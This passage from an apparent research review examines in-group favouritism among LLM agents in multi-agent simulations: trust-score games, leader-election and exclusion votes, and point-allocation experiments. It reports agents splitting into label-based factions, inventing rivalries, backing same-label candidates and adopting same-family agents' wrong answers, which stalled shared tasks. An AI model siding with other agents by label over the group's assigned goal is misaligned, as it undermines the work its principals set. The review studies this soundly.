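Every agent has a trust score for each of the other 19, which starts at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. The software changes these scores by fixed amounts. Cooperation raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.20, a compliment by 0.15 and an offer of alliance by 0.10. Criticism lowers it by 0.15 on both sides, and a neutral reply changes nothing. Gossip lowers the speaker's trust in the listener and the listener's trust in the absent agent by 0.05 each. "Trust" here is therefore a running tally of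 how two agents have treated each other, and agents never state how much they trust anyone.

Lee compared three conditions, with 20 runs of each for six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters:

- **Hidden:** the prompt doesn't show the partner's group.
- **Visible:** the prompt shows the group of the agent, its partner and everyone on the list of trust scores.
- **Budget:** the labels are visible, and an agent can cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

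The first measure is how much more an agent trusts its own group than the other. If *t*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s trust in agent *j*, then

biasᵢ = (mean of *t*ᵢⱼ over *i*'s own group) − (mean of *t*ᵢⱼ over the other group)

The second measure, action homophily, looks at single actions. If Δ*t* is the change in trust that an action produces, then

H = E[Δ*t* | same group] − E[Δ*t* | different group]

where E stands for the average. For example, Llama agents in the visible condition gave compliments on 11.9 percentage points more of their turns with their own group than of their turns with the other group, and were neutral correspondingly less often. Each compliment is worth 0.15, so this should produce a homophily of about 0.018. Lee measured 0.019.

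| Model | Bias, hidden | Bias, visible | Bias, budget | Homophily, visible | Homophily, budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

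Making the labels visible increased both measures in all six models, by more than chance would explain. Repeating the labels added to the increase in bias but wasn't necessary for it. When Lee removed the tags from the trust list, so that labels appeared twice in each prompt instead of up to 21 times, 34% to 80% of the increase remained.

Lee takes the zero in the hidden condition as support for the psychological theory that a group identity leads to discrimination only when something brings it to mind. The zero is weak evidence for this, because agents in the hidden condition could see their own tag but not their partner's, and an agent that can't tell who belongs to its group can't favour its members. The zeros do show that the software wasn't producing the bias by accident.

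### How small differences add up

One pair of turns by a Qwen agent in the Kappa group shows how the gap starts. The agent had a trust score of 0.50 for both partners, but it gave the Tilon partner a neutral greeting and the Kappa partner a compliment. The compliment raised two trust scores and the greeting raised none.

The agents' later prompts include the trust scores. The Kappa partner's next prompt shows a higher score for the agent that complimented it, which may make the partner more likely to return the kindness. That would raise both scores again. The Tilon partner has no such record to respond to, so a slight preference at the first meeting could lead to a larger one at the second.

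Lee ran no condition in which the labels were visible and the trust scores were not, so it is unclear how much this feedback matters. Adding up the average effect of each action can account for most of what happened. The 20 agents form 190 possible pairs, so any two agents meet about 2.6 times in 500 turns, and each meeting can change both agents' scores. With Qwen's average gap of 0.054 per action, the scores should end up about 0.14 apart. The actual gap was 0.10, perhaps because some scores had reached the maximum of 1. Feedback may have raised the average gap per action, but the totals can be explained without the gap feeding its own growth.

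Lee also ran simulations with fixed probabilities in place of a language model. In these, each percentage point of difference in compliments added about 0.012 to the final bias, roughly half of it because trust rises on both sides. This rate is too high for at least one real model, Llama, whose difference of 11.9 points would produce a bias of 0.14, more than four times the measured 0.033. Lee's own check gives a closer match because it combines Llama's smaller difference under the budget with its bias in the visible condition.

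The final scores also reflect two causes, because by the end of a run an agent has both seen the labels and built up a record of how members of each group treated it. If Kappas have been kinder to it than Tilons, it could favour Kappas for that reason alone. Comparing the hidden and visible conditions shows that the labels were needed, but it can't separate the direct effect of the labels from the effect of the treatment they led to.

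### Less kindness without more hostility

Making the labels visible changed who received kind actions but did not increase criticism or gossip in any of the six models. In the runs with a Falcon model, visible labels lowered average trust between groups from 0.672 to 0.624, while average trust within groups stayed at 0.670.

This is favouritism rather than hostile action. The result is weaker evidence that labels can't cause hostility, because agents hardly ever criticised or gossiped about anyone in any condition. Models trained to be polite might avoid both even if a label had made them less friendly.

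Another set of Lee's runs suggests that competitive framing may bring out gossip. The prompt told agents that cohesion could bring their group an advantage and that competition between the groups mattered. Qwen agents had gossiped on fewer than 0.1% of turns with the neutral prompt. With the competitive prompt, they gossiped on 7.4 percentage points more of their turns with the other group than with their own. The group labels were the same under both prompts, but only Qwen responded this way. Llama, Mistral and Gemma agents complimented nearly everyone, on 98–99% of turns, which left little room for favouritism.

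Lee also asked agents for a one-sentence reason for each action. When labels were visible, between 7% and 31% of the reasons named a group, depending on the model. One Qwen agent explained a neutral reply by writing "Since we are from rival groups", although the neutral prompt had not mentioned a rivalry. The required format puts the action before the reason, so the model had already written its choice when it explained it. The reasons therefore show that models can make up a rivalry from two invented group names, but they are poor evidence for Lee's conclusion that the models deliberately used the group in deciding.

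The favouritism is easy to miss in total counts of compliments and criticisms. When the labels became visible, Llama's use of each type of action changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points, but its compliments now went disproportionately to its own group. Finding this pattern requires breaking the counts down by sender and recipient.

### From favouritism to camps

Lee's agents could not choose their partners, so they could not form factions by choosing whom to deal with. Lee instead linked two agents whenever their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then calculated how strongly the links followed the labels. An agent has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other, so a network with no clustering by label scores about −0.05. With hidden labels, all six models were close to that score. With visible labels, Qwen rose to 0.09 and Falcon to 0.08, while the other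 four also rose but stayed slightly below zero. Most of the measured favouritism was therefore too weak to produce clear camps within 500 turns.

Whether stronger favouritism would do so is a question for theory as well as experiment. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 simple learning agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent adjusts its opinions and its trust in the speaker after every message, and agreement builds trust. The experimenters gave the agents arbitrary labels and made some of them biased by changing how much agreement they perceive:

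*h*′ = *h* + *b* κᵣκₑ

Here *h* is the listener's agreement with the message and *b* is the strength of the bias. The product κᵣκₑ is 1 if the listener and speaker share a label and −1 if they don't. When *b* is positive, the listener therefore overestimates its agreement with messages from its own group and underestimates its agreement with messages from the other group.

When the bias was weak or few agents had it, the population still split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When the bias was stronger or more agents had it, the camps matched the labels. When it was very strong, trust followed the labels regardless of the agents' opinions. Caticha and colleagues built the bias into their model, so the model can't explain where the bias comes from. It does show that a split into two hostile-looking camps is evidence of a label effect only if the camps match the labels.

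### Why the budget did not raise the bias

Bias was lower in Lee's budget condition than in the visible condition for all six models, although realistic conflict theory predicts more favouritism when resources are scarce. Lee tested only for an increase, so the paper has no significance test for the decrease. For Qwen and Llama, however, the decrease is more than three times the standard error implied by the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

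The budget rule could have caused some of this. If an agent tried to cooperate or offer an alliance after using up its allowance, the software replaced the action with a neutral one before updating any trust. Cooperation raises trust more than any other action, so the rule restricted the action through which favouritism had the largest effect.

The breakdown of Qwen's actions gives an estimate of how much the budget's limit on cooperation mattered. In the visible condition, Qwen agents cooperated with their own group on 15.8 percentage points more turns than with the other group. Under the budget, the difference was 7.0 points. Each act of cooperation counts for 0.20, so the smaller difference accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in Qwen's homophily. The rest came from a narrower gap in compliments, which the budget did not limit. The limit probably explains OLMo's result too. Without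 it, OLMo agents cooperated on 68% of their turns and were rarely kind in any other way. Under the budget, they were neutral on 77% of their turns.

This explanation doesn't fit Llama, whose agents almost never cooperated or offered alliances under the budget, so the rule had little to block. Yet their difference in compliments fell from 11.9 to 5.3 points. They also complimented their partners more often overall, on about 93% of turns instead of 85%, and Mistral agents showed a similar change. Reading about a limit on cooperation may have pushed these models towards the one friendly act it didn't restrict, and an agent that compliments almost everyone has less room to favour anyone.

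The budget also did not create a conflict between the groups the way the prizes at Robbers Cave did. Each agent had its own allowance, and a Kappa that cooperated took nothing away from a Tilon. Lee's result therefore provides little evidence about whether competition over a shared resource would increase favouritism.

### Does the effect need human text?

Group favouritism can arise in programs that have not been trained on any text. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod simulated agents that each had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent gave up a little of its score to help another if their tags differed by no more than the helper's tolerance. Agents had no memory, so they could not return favours. Those with higher scores left more copies of themselves. Clusters of agents with similar tags formed, and help became common.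 Roberts and Sherratt objected in 2002 that the rules forced agents with identical tags to help each other, and that cooperation broke down without this requirement.

Hammond and Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) simulated agents on a grid. Each agent had one of four colours and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help other neighbours. It could help all of its neighbours, none of them, only those of its own colour or only the others. Offspring appeared next to their parents and usually inherited their colour and rules. About three-quarters of the agents came to help only their own colour. Neighbours of the same colour were likely to be relatives with the same rule, so agents that helped their own colour tended to help others that would also help.

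More recently, researchers have found a colour bias in agents that learn during their own lifetime. The agents in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* were trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They saw only the pixels of a simple environment, and came to treat others differently by colour because they had more experience with some colours and had learned to associate them with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colours removed the bias, but unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

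So favouritism doesn't need human text, a sense of identity or even a brain. But in the last two cases, the colour was no longer arbitrary to the agent by the time it affected behaviour, because it had come to indicate who was related or what had brought rewards before. A new agent without that history would have no reason to favour one colour over another.

Language models respond to labels like Kappa and Tilon at the first meeting, before the labels have predicted anything. The cause must lie in training or in the prompt, and human writing about groups is the obvious candidate. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simpler task, in which models completed sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" or "They are". Tech Policy Press reports in *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* that further training on partisan text made models about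 five times more hostile towards an unspecified out-group. Removing sentences that praised the in-group or disparaged the out-group from the training text reduced the bias. This shows that training text can change how models write about "us" and "them", but completing a sentence is a very different task from dividing points or choosing whom to help.

Training on human text doesn't always produce the label effect, however. Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6-astra were trained on plenty of it and still split Chen's points evenly. Later training may have taught them to ignore irrelevant labels in general. Or they may have learned only that an even split is the right answer to this puzzle, and could still favour their own group when the choice looks less like an experiment.

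## Group labels inside a shared task

When an agent divides points between two labelled strangers, the label is almost the only thing in the prompt that it can respond to, whereas an agent working on a task has many other details to consider. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels still matter when agents share a task. They built groups from several model families (a family is one developer's line of models, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen), gave each group a single shared goal, and varied what the agents read about one another's family. The groups split along the labels and took longer to reach decisions, even though no agent earned anything by siding with its own family.

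### The tasks

In Leader Election, a group has to agree on one of its members. A round with 12 agents goes as follows:

1. Each agent reads a list of the others, its own last vote and any messages addressed to it.
2. It votes for one agent, possibly itself, picks exactly two others to contact and writes them a message.
3. The software delivers the message and the sender's vote to those two agents in the next round. Nobody else sees them.
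4. The group succeeds once a single candidate has at least three-quarters of the votes, here 9 of 12. If that hasn't happened after 20 rounds, the group fails.

In Exclusion, the agents vote on whom to remove. Removing an agent takes two-thirds of the remaining agents' votes, and the group wins once few enough agents are left. In the third task, the agents elect a leader while discussing one of 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test, and the leader's answer counts as the group's.

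The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of fairly small open models. They were either balanced, with the same number of agents from each family, or unbalanced, with more agents from one family, for example in a split of 4, 3 and 2. The unbalanced groups tested whether the effect depends on a majority. Each configuration of the two games had 50 runs, and each science question had one run per configuration.

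Without labels, the agents were listed only by names such as agent_0. With true labels, the list also gave each agent's model family, and each agent's prompt included its own. With shuffled labels, every agent was given a false family. For example, a Qwen model might be told it was a "Gpt" agent (the label for OpenAI's GPT-OSS), and the others would see it listed as Gpt too. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

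### From votes to factions

Del Giudice and colleagues first turn each run into an agreement graph, a network with a weighted link from each agent to every agent it contacted. Suppose agent 1 writes to agent 2 in four rounds, and three times agent 2's next vote matches the vote agent 1 sent. The link from 1 to 2 then has a weight of 3/4.

The first measure is the mean weight between agents with the same label divided by the mean weight between agents with different labels. If mean agreement is 0.6 within labels and 0.3 between them, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means labels make no difference.

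Pairs that never had contact count as zero in these means, so a ratio of 2 can also arise without any difference in how often agents match the votes of senders with each label. Suppose agents match a sender's vote 60% of the time regardless of the sender's label, but half of the pairs with different labels never have contact. The mean between labels is again 0.3. The ratio therefore reflects both whom agents write to and whose votes they match. A match also doesn't prove that the sender persuaded the other agent, since the two may already have agreed.

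The second measure looks for factions without using the labels. A standard algorithm divides the agents into communities whose members matched each other's votes unusually often. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then compares these communities with the labels:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (I_max − E[I])

Here *I* is how much information an agent's community gives about its label, E[*I*] is the value expected by chance, and *I*_max is the value when communities and labels match exactly. AMI is therefore about 0 for unrelated divisions and 1 for identical ones. In small groups, a few mismatched agents lower it sharply. If nine agents form three communities that match their three labels, except that two agents have swapped communities, AMI is 0.44.

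Chance can also push the ratio above 1. To check, the software reshuffles the labels of a finished run 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes, and counts how often the ratio is at least as high as the real one. Nine agents can form three groups of three in only 280 ways, so about one reshuffle in 280 reproduces the real grouping. Even a perfect split in a single nine-agent run therefore gets a p-value of about 0.005. Twelve agents can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways.

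Del Giudice and colleagues therefore pool the runs of each configuration, treating the run rather than the agent as the unit of analysis. They apply two tests to the ratio and two to AMI, correct for the number of tests, and call a configuration factional only if it passes all four.

### The split follows the visible label

In the two games, all 24 configurations with true or shuffled family labels were factional, and none of the 12 without labels were. The table gives the mean AMI for balanced groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents, in that order.

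| Labels the agents read | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | real families | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.04 |
| True families | real families | 0.53, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.61 |
| Shuffled families | visible labels | 0.35, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.69, 0.58, 0.59 |
| Shuffled families | real families | 0.10, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.05 |
| Shuffled colours | visible labels | 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.84 |

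In the shuffled runs, the communities match the labels rather than the real model families. They would match the families if agents sided with each other because copies of one model think alike. In one Leader Election run, a Qwen model labeled Gpt moved its vote to another agent labeled Gpt, arguing that backing a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence".

Unbalanced groups gave similar results, with two apparent exceptions. In groups of nine, the communities matched both the real families and the shuffled labels. The shuffling caused the match with the real families, because with families of 4, 3 and 2, giving every agent a false label means giving all members of one family the same one. The colours avoided this problem, and the match with the real families disappeared.

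The colours also rule out an explanation based on reputation. Model names can carry a strong reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that a preference score for texts by Claude fell from 60% under their true label to 18% when they were labelled Gemini. Teal and coral have no reputation, yet they also split the groups, and in Exclusion they did so more strongly than shuffled family names.

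The science questions produced the same pattern, with an AMI of 0.28 to 0.40 under true labels and at most 0.05 without them. The groups still split when Del Giudice and colleagues removed Gemma, but AMI in balanced groups fell by roughly 30% to 50%, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on the models. They tested no large proprietary models. Chen found no label effect in some of the newest of these, so groups of them might split less.

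### What the labels cost

The next table compares runs without labels with runs that had true labels, averaged over balanced and unbalanced groups. A failed run counts as using every round.

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
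| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Average success in the two games fell from 96% to 81%, not counting Exclusion with 25 agents, which hardly any group completed. Shuffled labels had similar effects, though often smaller.

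On the science questions, a group can fail by electing an agent with a wrong answer or by electing nobody, and the success rates don't distinguish the two. In one transcript, an agent kept the correct answer throughout but supported a candidate because they had the same label, and the group never elected a leader. In another, a Qwen agent with the correct answer voted for a second Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, after hearing from two Qwen agents, it adopted their wrong answer, which became the group's answer. Those two agents had also given it arguments, so the label may not have been the only reason it switched.

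The labels caused the difference, since nothing else changed. It is less certain that they did so by splitting the group. In Leader Election, agents with true labels also wrote at least 24% more per round, so the labels may simply have given them more to discuss. Groups can also stall without factions. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), copies of one model had to agree on a number, though none had a reason to prefer any particular one. Only 42% of the groups succeeded, and most failures were timeouts. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the success rate of the larger of two models from 75% to 59%, even though no malicious agents were present.

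A long stalemate is not enough to produce camps that match the labels. Of the 25-agent Exclusion runs without labels, 92% also failed to finish, yet their communities were almost unrelated to the families. Stalled votes might still produce factions, rather than the reverse, because a stuck group votes the same way round after round, which gives the algorithm more evidence of separate camps.

### Recognising a style or reading a label

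Agents might also recognise their own family by its writing. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this in groups of 12, using two scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to text.

The style score is the average log-probability per character that an agent's model assigns to another agent's message. A model tends to assign higher probability to text like its own. Messages from the agent's real family scored slightly higher, by at most 0.07, whether labels were absent, true or shuffled. Agents from the same family therefore write somewhat alike, but this resemblance, unlike the factions, doesn't change with the labels.

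The adoption score measures how probable another agent's vote, such as "VOTE: agent_4", is under an agent's model, given everything that agent had read just before it voted. Without labels, votes by agents of the same family were on average only slightly more probable than votes by other agents. The gap was larger with true labels. With shuffled labels, the more probable votes were those by agents that shared a label rather than a real family.

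Some model families differed from the average. In Exclusion, Gemma models assigned higher probability to the votes of other Gemma models even without labels, perhaps because they make similar choices. GPT-OSS models showed a positive gap in Exclusion with shuffled labels but not with true ones.

The adoption score also can't isolate a direct response to the label. An agent reads another agent's vote only if that agent contacts it. If agents write mostly to others with the same label, each agent will mostly read votes from its own group, and a model may assign a vote a higher probability simply because the vote appeared in a recent message. The label would still be the original cause, but part of its effect would come through the messages.

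A simpler experiment avoids this problem because the agents don't interact. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Every set came from the same pool of sentences, so the models couldn't tell from the writing style which model had chosen it. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 4.92 when that was true and 4.91 when it was false. Sets labelled as another model's scored 4.50 and 4.48.

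### A group identity or a convenient way to coordinate?

Del Giudice and colleagues see a parallel with minimal group experiments, in which people favour their own group for its own sake. But the agents had to agree on one of up to 25 nearly interchangeable candidates, and a label may simply have helped them choose.

A focal point is an option that people choose when they can't confer, because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. If two strangers will win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often say 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that language models often coordinate this way at least as well as people, and that they rely heavily on cues such as the order of the options.

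Without labels, a group in Leader Election might settle on the first agent in the list or on whoever campaigns first. With labels, agents have another rule that is easy to propose and follow, "support the candidate from my family". But this rule gives each family its own focal point, and when the families are balanced, none comes close to three-quarters of the votes. This would explain both the factions and the delays even if agents have no preference for their own kind.

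The rules may have encouraged this, because each agent had to contact exactly two others, and in balanced groups of 9 or 12 it had two fellow family members. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because balanced groups of 25 also split, even though each agent had four fellow family members.

Some messages suggest that agents preferred their own group and weren't only using labels to coordinate. Agents wrote of "our" influence and of a candidate being "similar to me". But an agent trying to build a coalition would also write this way, and a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined its choice. An experiment could separate the two explanations by marking one candidate with a star. If labels only help agents coordinate, all families should converge on the starred candidate and the factions should disappear. If agents prefer their own group, those whose label differs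 from the starred candidate's should refuse to support it.

The prompts also gave agents some reason to care who won. Only the leader would communicate with humans and pass on their orders to the group, and each agent had to judge who should "represent" the group. No points depended on the result, but an agent could reasonably prefer a representative like itself.

The winning condition in Exclusion contains a stronger hint. The group wins when the number of agents left is no greater than the size of the smallest family at the start. Del Giudice and colleagues chose this number so that the survivors could all come from any one family. But an agent that is told three may remain, and sees three members in its own family, could easily conclude that the game is about which family survives. One agent proposed removing a member of the Gpt group because that would reduce it from three to two and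 leave the other "factions" at three.

This may be why the communities matched the labels more closely in Exclusion than in Leader Election, although the games differ in other ways. Leader Election has no such number and still produced factions, so the rule can't be the only cause of factions. Repeating Exclusion with a number that matches no family would show how much the rule contributed.

The split isn't evidence of hostility in either game. Agents that divide their votes delay a decision, but they don't set out to harm anyone. In Exclusion, agents remove each other, but the rules require every agent to name someone in every round, and the whole group wins through removals. The agreement graph also records who voted alike rather than whom they voted against, so it can't show whether agents singled out other families.

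### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what the task requires, such as what each of the others is good at. The software that assigns the work can keep the model names for routing, debugging and accountability. In their games, hiding the names from the agents removed the factions with no drawback.

Hiding identities also reduces a related bias, in which agents favor an answer because of who gave it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied copies of a model that answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Normally the prompt says which earlier answer was the agent's own. When agents running Qwen-32B disagreed with another agent on medical questions, they switched to its answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. When the prompt listed the two answers in random order without saying whose they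 were, the figures were 51% and 49%. Unbiased agents should split evenly, because copies of one model are equally likely to be right.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve a group's answers. Hiding identities could also make answers worse if some agents know more than others. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the role of a doctor. Hiding the roles reduced agreement with the doctor by a third, but it did the same for a general assistant. The doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate, so we can't tell from this test what happens when one agent knows more than the others.

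Results from a more realistic system are inconclusive. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) hid model names from three agents that rate political statements and can revise their scores after seeing each other's. Hiding every name made the agents move slightly less towards the others' scores when all three ran the same model, and slightly more when each ran a different model, but neither difference was statistically significant. The mixed groups also couldn't have split by model family, since no two agents shared one.

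Hiding the labels would stop working if agents could identify each other by style. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and the models were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. But Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, reported that models can recognise their own writing from a sentence or two. A more capable model might be able to use the slight resemblance that the style score picked up. In the unlabelled games, though, no message named a family, and the agents showed no sign of sorting themselves by family.

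Hiding model names may also not be enough. The colours divided the groups even though they had no meaning, so any tag that several agents share might do the same. Agents on a software project often see tags such as team names, job titles or programming languages, and may need them for the work. Hiding these tags would not help agents with incompatible instructions, because they can undo each other's work without knowing who the others are.

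## How much comes from watching the group behave

The agents in the voting games split along their labels, but after a few rounds they had also read other agents' votes and messages. An agent might have backed its own group because that group was already voting together. Lee's 500-turn simulation also mixed the influence of labels with that of past behaviour. Separating the two requires changing the label and the record of past behaviour independently, which Chen did in an experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

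### The label effect and the history effect

Each run has eight agents, named A1 to A8, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Circle and Square. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The software writes each allocation into the logs of the giver and both recipients. An agent gives once per round and receives twice on average, so its log has about thirty entries by the end.

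Chen then asks each agent to make a series of single decisions about dividing points between two others. Agents don't remember one decision when they make the next. The decisions come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the log. If *F* is favouritism in points, then

label effect = F(labels, no history) − F(no labels, no history)

history effect = F(labels, history) − F(labels, no history)

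The task has two versions. In the free version, the agent has to give away all ten points. In the version with a stake, it can keep as many as it likes, so giving points away leaves it with fewer. The points have no use outside the game, so the stake only works to the extent that a model treats them as worth having.

The table shows both effects for some of the models, in points out of 10.

| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, stake | History effect, stake |
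|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In the free version, the label explained nearly all of gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. With a stake, history added twice as much as the label. The two effects added up to 6.65 points in the free version and 5.61 with a stake, which was the difference between an agent with both the label and the history and an agent with neither. The stake therefore made little difference to how much the agents ended up favouring their group, and mainly changed how much of that favouritism was there before they had any history.

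The pattern holds for most of the OpenAI models. Twelve of the fifteen had a label effect above 3 points in the free version, and in all twelve the effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points when there was a stake. With a stake, eleven had a history effect of about 3.5 to 8 points, each larger than the same model's label effect.

### Why the free version hid the history effect

Chen attributes the small history effect in the free version to a ceiling, because favouritism can't go above 10. The label alone took gpt-5.6-terra to 9.57, and history added the remaining 0.43. The o3 model also fits this explanation. Its label effect left it more than 5 points below the ceiling, and history added nearly all of those points even without a stake.

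The ceiling doesn't fully explain gpt-4.1-mini's result, though. Its total of 6.65 was more than 3 points below it, yet history still added almost nothing in the free version. This model may settle at a split of roughly 8 to 2, whichever cue produces it.

The version with a stake has a measurement problem of its own, because favouritism in points depends on how much an agent gives as well as on whom it prefers. If an agent gives away *g* points and a share *s* of them goes to its own group, then

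F = g(2s − 1)

Suppose that *s* is always three-quarters. An agent that gives away 4 points then shows favouritism of 2, and one that gives away all 10 shows favouritism of 5. If history raised the amount given from 4 to 10 without changing the agent's preference, Chen's measure would record a history effect of 3. Some of the history effect probably does come from added generosity, because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model, while agents with one kept at most 2.8 (gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-6-astra were exceptions). Generosity can't explain the whole effect, because it would never make an agent favour the other group, as agents did in some of Chen's later tests.

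The effect also grows with the length of the history, which Chen varied from 0 to 20 rounds. It reached its maximum after two rounds in gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.6-luna, while in gpt-4.1 and o3 it was still rising after ten.

The results for smaller models depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, gpt-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 and gpt-4o's fell from 2.45 to 0.58. The effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings for the nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine. Each figure comes from four to eight runs, which is enough to establish an effect of 4 or 8 points when runs agree closely, but not to rank models that differ by half a point.

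### Strangers with a familiar label

Chen tested whether agents favour members of their group simply because they know them, by adding a line to the log announcing two newcomers, one with each label, who had not yet interacted with anyone. History still raised gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism towards the newcomer from its own group by 3.49 points, almost as much as it did for familiar members. The agents had applied what they learned about the group to a stranger who was connected to it only by the label. An arbitrary label can therefore have little effect at first but a large one once agents have seen how its members behave.

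Most models still favour the agent from their own group when the labels are hidden at the moment of decision, for example when the prompt asks for a choice between A3 and A6 without mentioning their groups. But the log records which group A3 belongs to, so the model may be looking it up rather than acting on a lasting attitude that no longer needs the label.

Chen checked by giving the same two candidates new random names while leaving the log as it was. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 6.58 points to 0.11. With the labels visible, the new names made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 and changed the rest by at most 1.4 points. An agent therefore needs either a visible label or a person it can recognise, and without both it has no bias left. (Chen cites Lee as having mistaken recognition for lasting bias,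 but Lee found no favouritism when labels were hidden.)

The advice to hide labels from agents that work together won't help much if the agents can find out from their logs who belongs to which group.

### Scripted histories

In live play, the effects of the label and the history are still mixed, because the label affects the agents' first allocations, which then become part of the history. Chen therefore wrote the ten-round logs by hand. The agents read one of six scripted histories and then divided points under a stake, with the two candidates' labels hidden.

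| What the history contains | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-6-astra | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The agent's own group favours the other | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Groups favour themselves, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
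| Only the agent's own past favouritism | 5.07 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Only the favouritism of others | 4.21 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

When everyone had split evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for all fifteen OpenAI models. These agents had belonged to a group for ten rounds and read its name repeatedly, so neither membership nor familiarity is enough to produce the history effect.

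When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, every model did the same, so the models do not have a fixed preference for their own side. This result is also hard to explain as agents reciting experiments from their training data, since the boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured their own group. Generosity does not explain it either, because giving away more points can change the size of *F* but not its sign.

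In the fourth history, an individual's record conflicts with the group's. The member of the agent's own group had given it 0 to 2 points every time, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10. Eleven models favoured the generous outsider, but the four smallest, including gpt-4.1-mini, still favoured the stingy member of their own group. Chen concludes that models that can't keep track of individuals well enough rely on group membership instead. When the labels were visible, middle-sized models such as gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o moved back towards favouring their own group, so a label can make an agent give less weight to what it knows about an individual.

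### Conformity, repayment or habit

Chen attributes all this to conformity, with agents copying what they have seen their group do, applying it to strangers who carry the label, and making exceptions for individuals whose record they know. The scripted histories fit this explanation, but they fit at least two others nearly as well.

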